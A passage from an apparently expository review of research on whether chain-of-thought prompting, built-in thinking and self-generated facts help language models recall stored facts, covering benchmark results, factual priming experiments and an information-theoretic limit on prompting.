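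StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether JPEG would be a good format for an image of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man*. The method's apparent gain of 42 points, from 12.7% to 54.8%, came from formatting. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so a score of 12.7% suggests that most of the direct outputs contained no usable "yes" or "no". With the plain phrase, the direct prompt scored 54.3% and the chain 52.3%. The same problem inflated the gain on Coin Flip, but a real gain of 34 points remains.

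All the usable StrategyQA scores are also close to what guessing would give. The test was probably too hard for InstructGPT to show whether writing out facts helps, so the small drop in score isn't good evidence that doing so hurts.

The result for CommonsenseQA is clearer. Zero-shot chain of thought lowered InstructGPT's accuracy, which had been well above guessing, by 4.2 points with one answer phrase and 8.6 with the other. Generated facts had raised T5's accuracy on the same test by about seven points, but T5 started from 39.89%. InstructGPT could already answer most of the questions directly, so a chain of thought had more right answers to turn into wrong ones.

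Even in arithmetic, a chain of thought leads to some wrong answers that the model would otherwise get right. On GSM8K, the largest PaLM solved 35.3% of the problems only with a chain and 4.8% only without one. Kojima and colleagues attributed some of the failures with a chain to a fault that made PaLM write endless blank lines after the step-by-step sentence.

### What goes wrong in the chains

To see why answers to knowledge questions didn't improve, Kojima and colleagues read 100 of InstructGPT's chains of thought for CommonsenseQA, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. They attributed 62% of the wrong answers to commonsense mistakes, 28% to logical mistakes and none to factual mistakes.

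One question is where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The chain of thought starts with a child's room, which is the right answer and the one InstructGPT gave when asked directly. It then adds that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and ends with the answer "house". Each step is true, but the extra step replaced the best option with a vaguer answer.

The count of zero factual mistakes depends on where one draws the line between facts and common sense. In another chain, InstructGPT ruled out reading as an answer because a reader "would be looking at the book, not moving their eyes around". That claim is false, so Kojima and colleagues must have counted it in another category. Commonsense questions also rarely require obscure facts, so the zero doesn't show how often a chain would contain invented dates or names.

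In 22% of the right answers, the chain of thought was faulty, usually because the model didn't narrow the options to one. When asked what is likely to satisfy someone's curiosity, InstructGPT concluded that the answer was "A, B, C, D, or E". The program took the first letter, which happened to be right.

Chains for MultiArith failed in other ways. The most distinctive error was carrying on after reaching the answer. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The question is how much he spent on the ride. InstructGPT correctly worked out 81 dollars, then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he paid for all the tickets and answered 36. Adding an unnecessary step accounted for 10% of the wrong answers with the bare sentence, but only 2.4% of those with worked examples, perhaps because the examples show where a solution should stop. In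 other cases the model restated the problem without solving it, or reached its 128-token limit before finishing.

### Chains compared with generated facts

A chain can contain the same kind of fact as a knowledge statement. For the *Vitruvian Man* question, InstructGPT wrote that JPEG compression loses some image data and that the drawing has many small details. It then concluded that compression would degrade the details and correctly answered "No". The chain contains both facts and the inference that connects them. Liu and colleagues' inference model would receive only one of these facts at a time, so a chain is better suited to questions that require combining several facts.

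The connection between steps can also spread errors, because a false first sentence becomes part of the input to every later step. In generated-knowledge prompting, a false statement affects only the prompt that contains it, though it can still decide the answer under the maximum rule.

Liu and colleagues choose among the answers that many statements lead to, whereas Kojima and colleagues' basic method follows a single chain and has no alternative answer if that chain is bad. Sampling many chains and taking the most common answer, a procedure called self-consistency, makes up for much of this weakness. Using 40 chains per problem instead of one raised the largest PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1%. That 27-point increase is nearly as large as the 30.5 points gained by adding the step-by-step sentence.

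Another difference is that generated-knowledge prompting finishes the statement before the inference model starts on the answer, while a step-by-step instruction doesn't guarantee that the reasoning comes first. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4 for whole-number scores and compared them with people's judgements. After they added "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4 sometimes reasoned first, but at other times it gave the score first and the reasoning afterwards, or no reasoning at all. Reasoning that follows a score can't have influenced it, so it is only a justification. An instruction to give reasons first fixed the order, but the scores still matched people's judgements less well than scores given without any reasoning.

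The second prompt in Kojima and colleagues' method ensures that the final answer comes after the chain of thought. But the model can still begin the chain with an answer and then justify it, and the final answer is likely to repeat that first one. A knowledge statement can also reveal the answer.

Neither approach wins consistently in direct comparisons. Recitation beat chain of thought on HotpotQA, but prompts for reasoning beat a self-generated document in Preet and colleagues' tests on ordinary models. The type of question may explain the difference, since the first comparison used open questions that need several facts and the second used multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and mathematics.

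### A wider test

To find which kinds of task benefit from chain of thought, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that had compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct prompt on the same model and test set. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.1 without chain of thought and 56.8 with it. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because a chain takes more computation than a direct answer and the same computation might have achieved more if used another way.

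They also ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets. The table gives the averages without worked examples.

| Type of question | Direct | Chain of thought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers problems that require inferences from a text in ordinary language, such as murder mysteries and law-school admission questions.

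Much of the 4.2-point gain on knowledge comes from mathematics. Two of the four knowledge sets are MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and a harder version called MMLU Pro. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions in both by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. On MMLU, only about a tenth of the questions were in the group with an equals sign, but they accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain.

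That figure is near the top of the range. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for Qwen 2 7B, but 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B. On average across the published figures for all 14 models, chain of thought added 3.6 points on MMLU, 1.6 of which came from questions without an equals sign. On MMLU Pro it added 11.7 points, 1.3 of which came from such questions. Chain of thought therefore seems to help with non-mathematical exam questions, but only slightly.

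A further experiment by Sprague and colleagues helps explain why mathematics benefits so much. They separated planning a solution from carrying it out, using a short Python program as the plan. Given a few examples, Llama 3.1 70B solved 39.1% of GSM8K directly. When it wrote the program and then gave the answer at once, it solved 42.2%. When it wrote the program and then worked through it step by step, it solved 94.7%. The plan helped little unless the model also wrote down the intermediate results. On a version of the test with larger numbers, an ordinary chain of thought reached 47.8%, while running the model's program in Python reached 68.0%, so a computer can do much of what a chain does for arithmetic better. This explanation gives no reason to expect a large gain on questions that involve no calculation, such as which band first played at a certain club.

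On these newer models, chain of thought had different effects on the two knowledge-related datasets from 2022. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered accuracy for nine of the 14 models, much as it had for InstructGPT. On StrategyQA, Sprague and colleagues found a consistent improvement in ten models. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.4%, for example, although GPT-4o's fell from 85.5% to 84.5%. Since these models scored well above guessing, this is better evidence than the original result. It suggests that a chain can help when a question requires a model to recall several facts and combine them, at least if the model doesn't already do this well without one.

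Chain of thought clearly hurts performance on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports that it lowers performance in implicit statistical learning, visual recognition and classifying patterns that contain exceptions, all tasks where thinking also makes people perform worse.

Sprague and colleagues' results are strong evidence about exam-style questions but little evidence about open questions that a model answers closed-book. Twelve of their 20 datasets were multiple choice, including all four knowledge datasets. In a multiple-choice question the right answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to recognise it. If a chain mainly helps a model recall a name it has trouble retrieving, a test that lists the name as an option will mostly fail to detect that benefit. To see whether the format mattered, Sprague and colleagues also looked at two datasets that weren't multiple choice.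 They found little or no gain there either, but they classed both datasets as soft reasoning, not knowledge.

### Models that reason by default

In all of these comparisons, the direct prompt was supposed to stop the model from reasoning. Current models reason without being asked, so in practice the step-by-step instruction can only add to that reasoning.

The instruction was losing its effect on familiar tests even before reasoning models became standard. A small replication on a personal blog, *chain-of-thought in large language models*, ran versions of GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA and found accuracy of 93% to 96% with every prompt. This is weak evidence by itself, and scores that high leave little room for any prompt to help. But it is consistent with Preet and colleagues' larger test, where prompts for reasoning made no measurable difference to four reasoning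 models.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, looked specifically at recall. They gave four reasoning models open questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, closed-book, with and without "think step-by-step" in the prompt. Another model extracted a single answer from each response, and they checked whether it contained an accepted answer. For comparison, they also used MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows accuracy without and then with the instruction, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

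| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1 → 61.2* | 30.7 → 32.0 | 80.9 → 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1 → 56.1* | 28.0 → 28.7 | 85.8 → 84.8* |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7 → 12.8 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8 → 91.5* | 57.0 → 58.1* | 90.4 → 91.6* |

Recall improved in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. The effect is small but consistent enough to be fairly believable. On MATH, accuracy fell in three models, though only Olmo's loss was significant. Ma and Hewitt suggest that training on mathematics has already taught these models to reason well about mathematical problems, and that they have had less training in reasoning their way to a fact. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation very well, because the instruction helped it at least as much on MATH as on recall.

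The trace makes a far bigger difference than the instruction. When Ma and Hewitt forced the three open-weight models to leave the trace empty, recall fell by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 24.6% on Natural Questions. These questions listed no options, and very few would involve arithmetic, so multiple-choice tests could miss this kind of gain. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost less than a point on either set. For someone using a current model to answer factual questions, leaving thinking on therefore matters much more than adding a sentence to the prompt. The sentence is still worth trying because it is easy to add, but a gain of about one point is too small to notice without a large test.

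Training might help if models aren't reasoning about facts as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. An attempt earned 1 point for an exact match with an accepted answer and 0.5 for a longer answer that contained one, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The researchers did not score the content of the reasoning trace.

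| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA (exact match) | 71.5 | 74.5 |

The increase on TriviaQA is the least informative, because the model had been trained on questions of exactly that kind. Exact-match accuracy there rose even more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, presumably because the model learned to give short answers in the expected form. The smaller gains on the other sets are stronger evidence that the model got better at recalling facts it already stored. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the change wasn't significant, and a model of this size probably never learned most of the answers.

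Ma and Hewitt compared reinforcement learning with a simpler kind of training, in which the model learned to imitate its own earlier traces that had led to right answers. The simpler training raised TriviaQA accuracy only to 63.8%, less than reinforcement learning did. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved accuracy further, even after reinforcement learning.

The traces didn't obviously improve. Their average length grew only from 94 tokens to 107. On many questions that the model got right only after training, it named the right answer earlier in the trace but didn't reason more deeply. The reward didn't produce the traces Ma and Hewitt had hoped for, which would work through related ideas, such as recalling Australia's capital by thinking of its major cities and of purpose-built capitals. They point out that the right reasoning for recall is whatever text leads the model to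 the fact, even if it doesn't look like an argument to a human reader.

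## Why writing related facts helps a model recall others

Text that a model writes before its answer could help by supplying premises the model can use to work out the answer, by letting the network do more computation, or by helping the model recall a fact it had already stored. To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of what a model has stored that doesn't depend on whether it can answer an ordinary question.

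### Facts that models store but can't recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile for this purpose, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions for each. An automated pipeline chose facts that have one stable answer and are hard to guess. It discarded a fact if web searches turned up more than one answer to any of its questions.

One of the facts is that bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and have it continue the text. In a second test, they give it nearly the same passage and then ask for the name.

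Four short questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct questions, where the answer is the item that comes later in the article (who was the bassist?). The other two are reverse questions, where the answer is the item that comes first (which band did Paterson help to form?). Each type has a formal and a conversational version. The last four questions repeat these as multiple-choice questions with four options.

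Each model answers every question eight times, and another model marks the responses. If $c_q$ responses to question $q$ are right and $i_q$ are wrong, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

With $E_f$ for the two passage tests of a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for its four short questions, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

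A model has encoded a fact if it usually succeeds on at least one passage test, and knows it if it usually succeeds on all four short questions. The encoding tests always run with thinking off, so that the model can't derive the answer from other facts. The recall tests run both with and without thinking.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. The table shows results for six of them as percentages of all the facts. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models have no built-in thinking, so for them "thinking" means a chain-of-thought prompt.

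| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Larger models mainly store more facts. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts encoded rose from 14% to 76%, and the share encoded but never recalled also rose, from 13% to 32%.

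The definitions make this gap look wider than it would for a single ordinary question. A fact counts as "encoded" after one success with about a hundred words of helpful context, but as "known" only after four successes with no context. For 40% to 50% of the facts that counted as unknown, the larger models missed only the reverse questions. On direct questions alone, which are easier, GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it still missed about one in six. The main findings also held when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99.

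WikiProfile covers only Wikipedia, which developers probably make sure to include in training. Models may well have encoded a much smaller share of specialist facts.

The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing formal with conversational wording of the questions and found no significant difference in any of them. The passage tests, however, drew out many facts that the short questions missed. This suggests that when a model fails to recall a stored fact, changing the text around the question helps more than rephrasing the question.

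### What thinking recovers

In the models with built-in thinking, turning it on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Recalling each fact in WikiProfile takes only one step, so there was little for the models to work out. The gap between these rates is therefore good evidence that thinking mainly gives access to stored facts, although the second rate is based on few cases for the best models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had failed to encode only about 40 facts.

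The recovery rates also count only the facts that a model recalled with thinking but not without it. Calderon and colleagues note that the reverse happened for some facts, so the net improvement is somewhat smaller.

Thinking improved recall of rare facts more than popular ones. The researchers used page views as a rough measure of popularity and compared facts from the least-visited fifth of pages with those from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, however, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Reverse questions showed a similar pattern. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between the two types from 9 points to 2.

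Thinking helps most with rare facts, largely because direct recall is weakest there and leaves more to recover. It recovered about 55% of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but missed, and about 73% of the popular ones. For GPT-5, it recovered roughly 70% in both directions. So a rare fact that a model has missed is still harder to recover than a popular one.

In most of the models with built-in thinking, the share of questions that the model got right nearly every time rose with thinking. More varied answers can't cause that by themselves, although they may help explain why at least one of eight answers was right more often.

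The chain-of-thought prompts worked differently. They made the Gemma models, which range from 4 to 27 billion parameters, more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently, as you would expect if their answers became more varied. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both counts. According to the figures in the table, the prompt recovered about 34% of the encoded facts that GPT-4.1 couldn't recall directly, and 21% of those that Gemma 3 27B couldn't. Built-in thinking therefore seems to draw out facts better than a prompt does, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

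### Answers that repeated attempts don't reach

A model that gives a wrong answer once may give the right one on another attempt. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether thinking only makes correct answers more frequent or also produces correct answers that the model would hardly ever give without it. They ran three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off.

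The models answered 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book tests. The first, SimpleQA-Verified, is a corrected selection from SimpleQA. The second, EntityQuestions, makes questions from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?", and the researchers kept four templates whose answers are hard to guess because so many names are possible.

Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. They made 100 attempts per question in each mode. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a question are right, the standard estimate is

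$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all the questions. The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ contain no right answer. For a question with 2 right answers in 100 attempts, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. A high pass@50 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 50 answers is right, but it does show that the right answer is within the model's reach.

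Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and the gap between scores with and without thinking often widened as $k$ grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed, because the model without thinking would also produce those answers given enough attempts.

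In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to recall facts without writing any reasoning, rewarding correct direct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in the training questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The trained models often did as well in one or two attempts as the originals did in 16 or 32. Given 256 attempts, though, the original models could usually recall the same facts.

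This shows that training can also improve recall, by making a stored fact come out directly without related text. It makes the result for thinking more striking, because with thinking the model reached answers that 100 direct attempts missed. The comparison is loose, however, because the models and tests were different, and 256 attempts might have narrowed the gap for thinking too.

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in many attempts. Yang and colleagues found questions whose right answer never appeared in 128 attempts before training. After training, the models answered between 6% and 13% of these questions correctly on the first try, compared with about 52% of questions whose right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times.

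Gekhman and colleagues also checked whether thinking helped by breaking complicated questions into steps. To compare groups of questions, they summarised the whole range of $k$ in one number, a weighted average of the relative improvement:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\,(T_k - D_k)/D_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}.$$

Here $T_k$ is pass@k with thinking and $D_k$ is pass@k without it. Large values of $k$ count more. SimpleQA-Verified labels about a tenth of its questions as needing several steps, and separately labels those that need reasoning. Questions with either label didn't benefit more from thinking than the rest. There were too few for a precise comparison, but about 90% of the questions need only one step, so breaking questions into steps couldn't explain most of the improvement.

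The weakest of the three models had the highest $\Omega$. That may mean weaker models have more knowledge they can't reach directly, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest. But $\Omega$ is a relative measure, so the same gain in points produces a higher value for a model with a lower starting score.

### Computation without content

Even a meaningless trace could help, because a longer trace allows more calculation before the answer. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and later tokens can use the intermediate results of earlier ones.

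To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer with this filler instead. It scored 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6% with thinking off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

That comparison alone doesn't prove that computation was responsible, because the model might simply answer better in thinking mode, perhaps from seeing more examples of it in training. The researchers therefore ran a version in which "Let me think." appeared only once. Both versions used thinking mode and had no useful content, so they differed only in length. The long filler consistently did better, which is strong evidence that the extra computation helps.

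In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. With thinking off, it answered 2019. With thinking on, it gave the right year, 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't run. The long filler also led to 2018, while the single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer. A model that is already close could easily get the year right by luck, so this example illustrates the effect but doesn't prove it.

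On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as the filler grew to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The decline shows that length isn't valuable in itself. Real reasoning traces may not have the same limit, though, because models don't normally write one sentence thousands of times.

For a single attempt, filler produced much of the benefit. With its own traces, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Those scores exclude 25 questions from the first test and 39 from the second, so they aren't exactly comparable with the others. Even if the model had answered all the missing questions correctly, filler would still account for about 60% of the gain on the first test and 75% on the second. Some of that share may come from thinking mode itself rather than from computation.

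No amount of filler matched real thinking over the full range of $k$. The content of a trace therefore seems to matter most for answers the model rarely gives.

Adding filler to a prompt probably won't have the same effect in models without built-in thinking. Gekhman and colleagues point out that early studies of chain-of-thought prompting found no benefit from filler, and that later work produced a benefit by training models specifically to use it. Their own result suggests that models trained to reason learn to use the extra tokens without that training.

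### Factual priming

The traces for these questions rarely contained a chain of logic. More often they contained lists of possible answers, plans for a search or related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to recall, and called this effect factual priming. The name comes from psychology, where priming means that thinking about one idea brings related ideas to mind more easily.

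Their test took the facts out of the traces and gave them to the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off. It worked as follows:

1. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted every complete factual statement from a trace, with instructions to add nothing of its own.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that gave away the answer. It did this once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had originally given, since the two could differ.
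4. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the question and the remaining facts, and answered without thinking.

A list of facts also adds computation, so the researchers compared it with filler of the same length, a repeated sentence saying that the context contained no facts. The real facts did considerably better. A short list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k that came from full thinking. When the researchers left thinking on and replaced the trace with the list, results improved further, and on EntityQuestions they matched full thinking with far less text.

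One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" with thinking off. When thinking was on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and left the other nine. The model named Birendra again when given those nine statements with thinking off, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length.

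The list probably helped because text about Nepal's kings often names them in order, so after nine names the tenth is a likely continuation. A direct question about the tenth king does not provide that sequence. Sun and colleagues' comparison with reciting the digits of pi fits this case well.

A similar explanation may apply to facts that don't form a list. The encoding tests in WikiProfile show that a model can often complete a fact when given the text that usually comes before it. By writing related facts, a model may recreate some of that context. Calderon and colleagues suggest this for the Oasis question, where recalling the band's early years in Manchester might help the model recall the club where the band first played. Nobody has tested directly whether facts help more when they resemble the original passage, but the idea fits both sets of results.

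The filter in the third step removes a statement only if it links the answer to the question, so the answer's name can still appear in other statements. The model could then pick the name from the list without recalling the answer. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed every statement that mentioned the correct answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still clearly more than the filler, so seeing the name accounted for only part of the benefit.

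This experiment closely resembles generated-knowledge prompting, and its filler serves the same purpose as the random sentences Liu and colleagues used. It is better evidence than most of Liu and colleagues' experiments that the facts draw out stored knowledge, because the same model wrote the facts and answered the questions, and the questions had specific names and dates as answers.

The experiment also differs from Liu and colleagues' method in important ways. Its facts came from the traces of a model trained to reason, while their generator had only five demonstrations to guide it. The experiment put all the facts into one prompt, so the model could combine them. Its filter needed the correct answer, which is available only in a test. The experiment helps explain why generated knowledge can work, but it doesn't show that simply asking for facts would work as well as thinking.

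Priming doesn't depend on the facts being true, but Gekhman and colleagues found that traces containing a false fact were less likely to end in a correct answer.

### Facts written to help another model

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the generator, to write facts for another, the inference model. The inference model received a question and up to ten short facts from a search, such as a person's name linked to a place of birth. The researchers removed any fact that contained the answer. The generator then added more facts, and the researchers rewarded it when the inference model answered correctly. The inference model never changed, so any improvement in its answers had to come from the added facts.

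They compared this with other ways of using the same question and search results. The table shows accuracy for two small models on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, and on two sets of mostly single-fact questions. In the recitation method, from Sun and colleagues, the model first writes a passage from memory. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned in response to a chain-of-thought prompt, while Qwen3-8B has thinking built in.

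| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: MuSiQue | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B: MuSiQue | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 13.4 | 28.7 | 51.6 | 14.8 | 30.8 | 50.9 |
| With reasoning | 13.6 | 28.3 | 51.2 | 18.4 | 33.8 | **60.1** |
| Recitation | 17.6 | **34.8** | **57.4** | 19.6 | **35.3** | 58.5 |
| Trained generator | **20.0** | 30.8 | 54.0 | **22.4** | 31.3 | 59.7 |

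A chain-of-thought prompt made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B, while reciting a passage added four to six points on all three tests. Both methods have the model write text before answering, so the type of text evidently matters. A prompt that explicitly asks for facts seems better for a model like this one. Qwen3-8B gained from thinking as well, by up to nine points on TriviaQA, and recitation had no clear advantage over thinking there.

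The trained generator did best on MuSiQue, but Ying and colleagues had trained it on other questions from the same dataset. On the other two tests, they used a generator trained on HotpotQA, and the results were less impressive. Training can also improve a model in ways unrelated to writing facts, so a fairer comparison is with models that received the same kind of training but answered directly. Those models scored 16.2% and 20.2% on MuSiQue. Compared with them, writing the facts added about four points for Qwen2.5-7B and two for Qwen3-8B.

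The added facts may also have included the answer. The researchers had removed the answer from the search results, and the generator was rewarded whenever the inference model got the question right, so it could do well by stating the answer outright. Another language model judged that over 80% of the added facts were true links missing from the search results. This rules out simple copying from those results, but it doesn't show whether the generator wrote related facts or just the answer. The filtered lists in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment are better evidence for factual priming.

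### Recall and recognition

Sprague and colleagues found only small gains from chain of thought on multiple-choice knowledge tests, which is puzzling if writing text helps a model recall facts. The listed options may leave little to recall. That explanation holds only if models recognise an answer more easily than they produce one, and if chain of thought helps less when the options are present.

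The multiple-choice questions in WikiProfile support the first part of this explanation. When answering without thinking, nearly all the models recalled fewer facts on open questions asked in reverse than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When the questions came with four options, the reverse ones were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. A model that can't name the band Bobby Paterson helped to form may therefore still pick Love and Money from a list.

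Luck probably doesn't explain this. The wrong options were plausible names of the same kind, the order of the options changed between attempts, and a model had to be right more than half the time on both wordings. A model that always favours one name could still pass by chance on some facts, but that bias would help on direct questions as well as reverse ones.

The second part, that thinking helps less when options are present, is untested here because Calderon and colleagues report their multiple-choice results only with thinking off. They found that options can remove one kind of recall problem, so it is reasonable to expect thinking to add less when options are given, but the size of the effect is unknown.

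Results on MuSiQue may seem to count against the explanation. The benchmark asks for short answers without listing options, and Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from chain of thought on it. Their 14 models averaged 63.5% with a direct prompt and 62.4% with chain of thought. Six models improved and eight got worse, but most of the average loss came from Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 69.0% to 56.3%.

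But those scores are too high for a test of recall. Qwen2.5-7B got only 13.4% of MuSiQue questions right in Ying and colleagues' experiment, where it had to answer from memory. The older Qwen 2 7B scored 65.1% with a direct prompt in Sprague and colleagues' test. More lenient marking could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. The most likely reason is that the models in Sprague and colleagues' test had MuSiQue's source passages in the prompt. If so, the answer was already in view, as it is in a multiple-choice question, and the test measured how well models combine what they read. We could then learn little about recall from the lack of a gain.

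The type of reasoning may matter as much as the type of question. Sprague and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompts on models from 2024 and earlier, all without built-in thinking. Such prompts don't reliably improve recall on open questions either. They didn't help Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions or TriviaQA, and Yang and colleagues found that they helped some models on some tests but not others. Built-in thinking has a better record on open questions. It helped Qwen3-8B on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the three open-weight models that Ma and Hewitt tested all did worse without it, though the smallest did only slightly worse.

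The small gains on multiple-choice tests could therefore come from the listed options, from using prompts instead of built-in thinking, or from both. Separating these causes would require testing the same facts with and without options, and comparing direct answers, chain-of-thought prompting and built-in thinking in each format.

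## What happens when the model does not have the fact

Thinking helps much less with facts that a model never stored. If someone's date of birth never appeared in the training text, the model can write about the person's job, home town and family, but none of this narrows down the date. The extra text can still change the response from "I don't know" to a confident guess.

### A limit on what prompting can add

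Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) proved in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that no amount of prompting adds information about an arbitrary fact. They call a fact arbitrary when its correct answer $A$ is equally likely to be any of $m$ candidates and other facts give no clue to it.

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much information the model holds about the answer. It is the average amount by which access to the model reduces uncertainty about the answer. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely candidates.

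The proof covers any method that only queries a fixed model. The method may send many prompts, base each one on earlier outputs, and read the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. That includes chain of thought, voting over many samples, and generated-knowledge prompting with a single model. Every output comes from the same weights and nothing in the procedure consults the true answer, so the true answer can affect the text only through the weights. If $\hat p$ is the model, $T$ the whole transcript and $\hat R$ the final response, then

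$$I(A; \hat R) \le I(A; T) \le I(A; \hat p).$$

Each step, from the weights to the transcript and from the transcript to the response, can lose information but can't add any. When one model writes statements for another, as GPT-3 did for T5, the limit is the two models' combined information.

A limit on information also sets a minimum error rate. At the start, the uncertainty about the answer is $\log m$. The response removes at most $I$ of it, so at least $\log m - I$ remains. Now suppose someone has seen the response and wants to find out the true answer. They need at most $\log 2$, or one bit, to learn whether the response is right. If it is wrong, they need at most another $\log m$ to identify the right candidate. The remaining uncertainty is therefore no more than $\log 2 + P(\text{error}) \log m$, which gives

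$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

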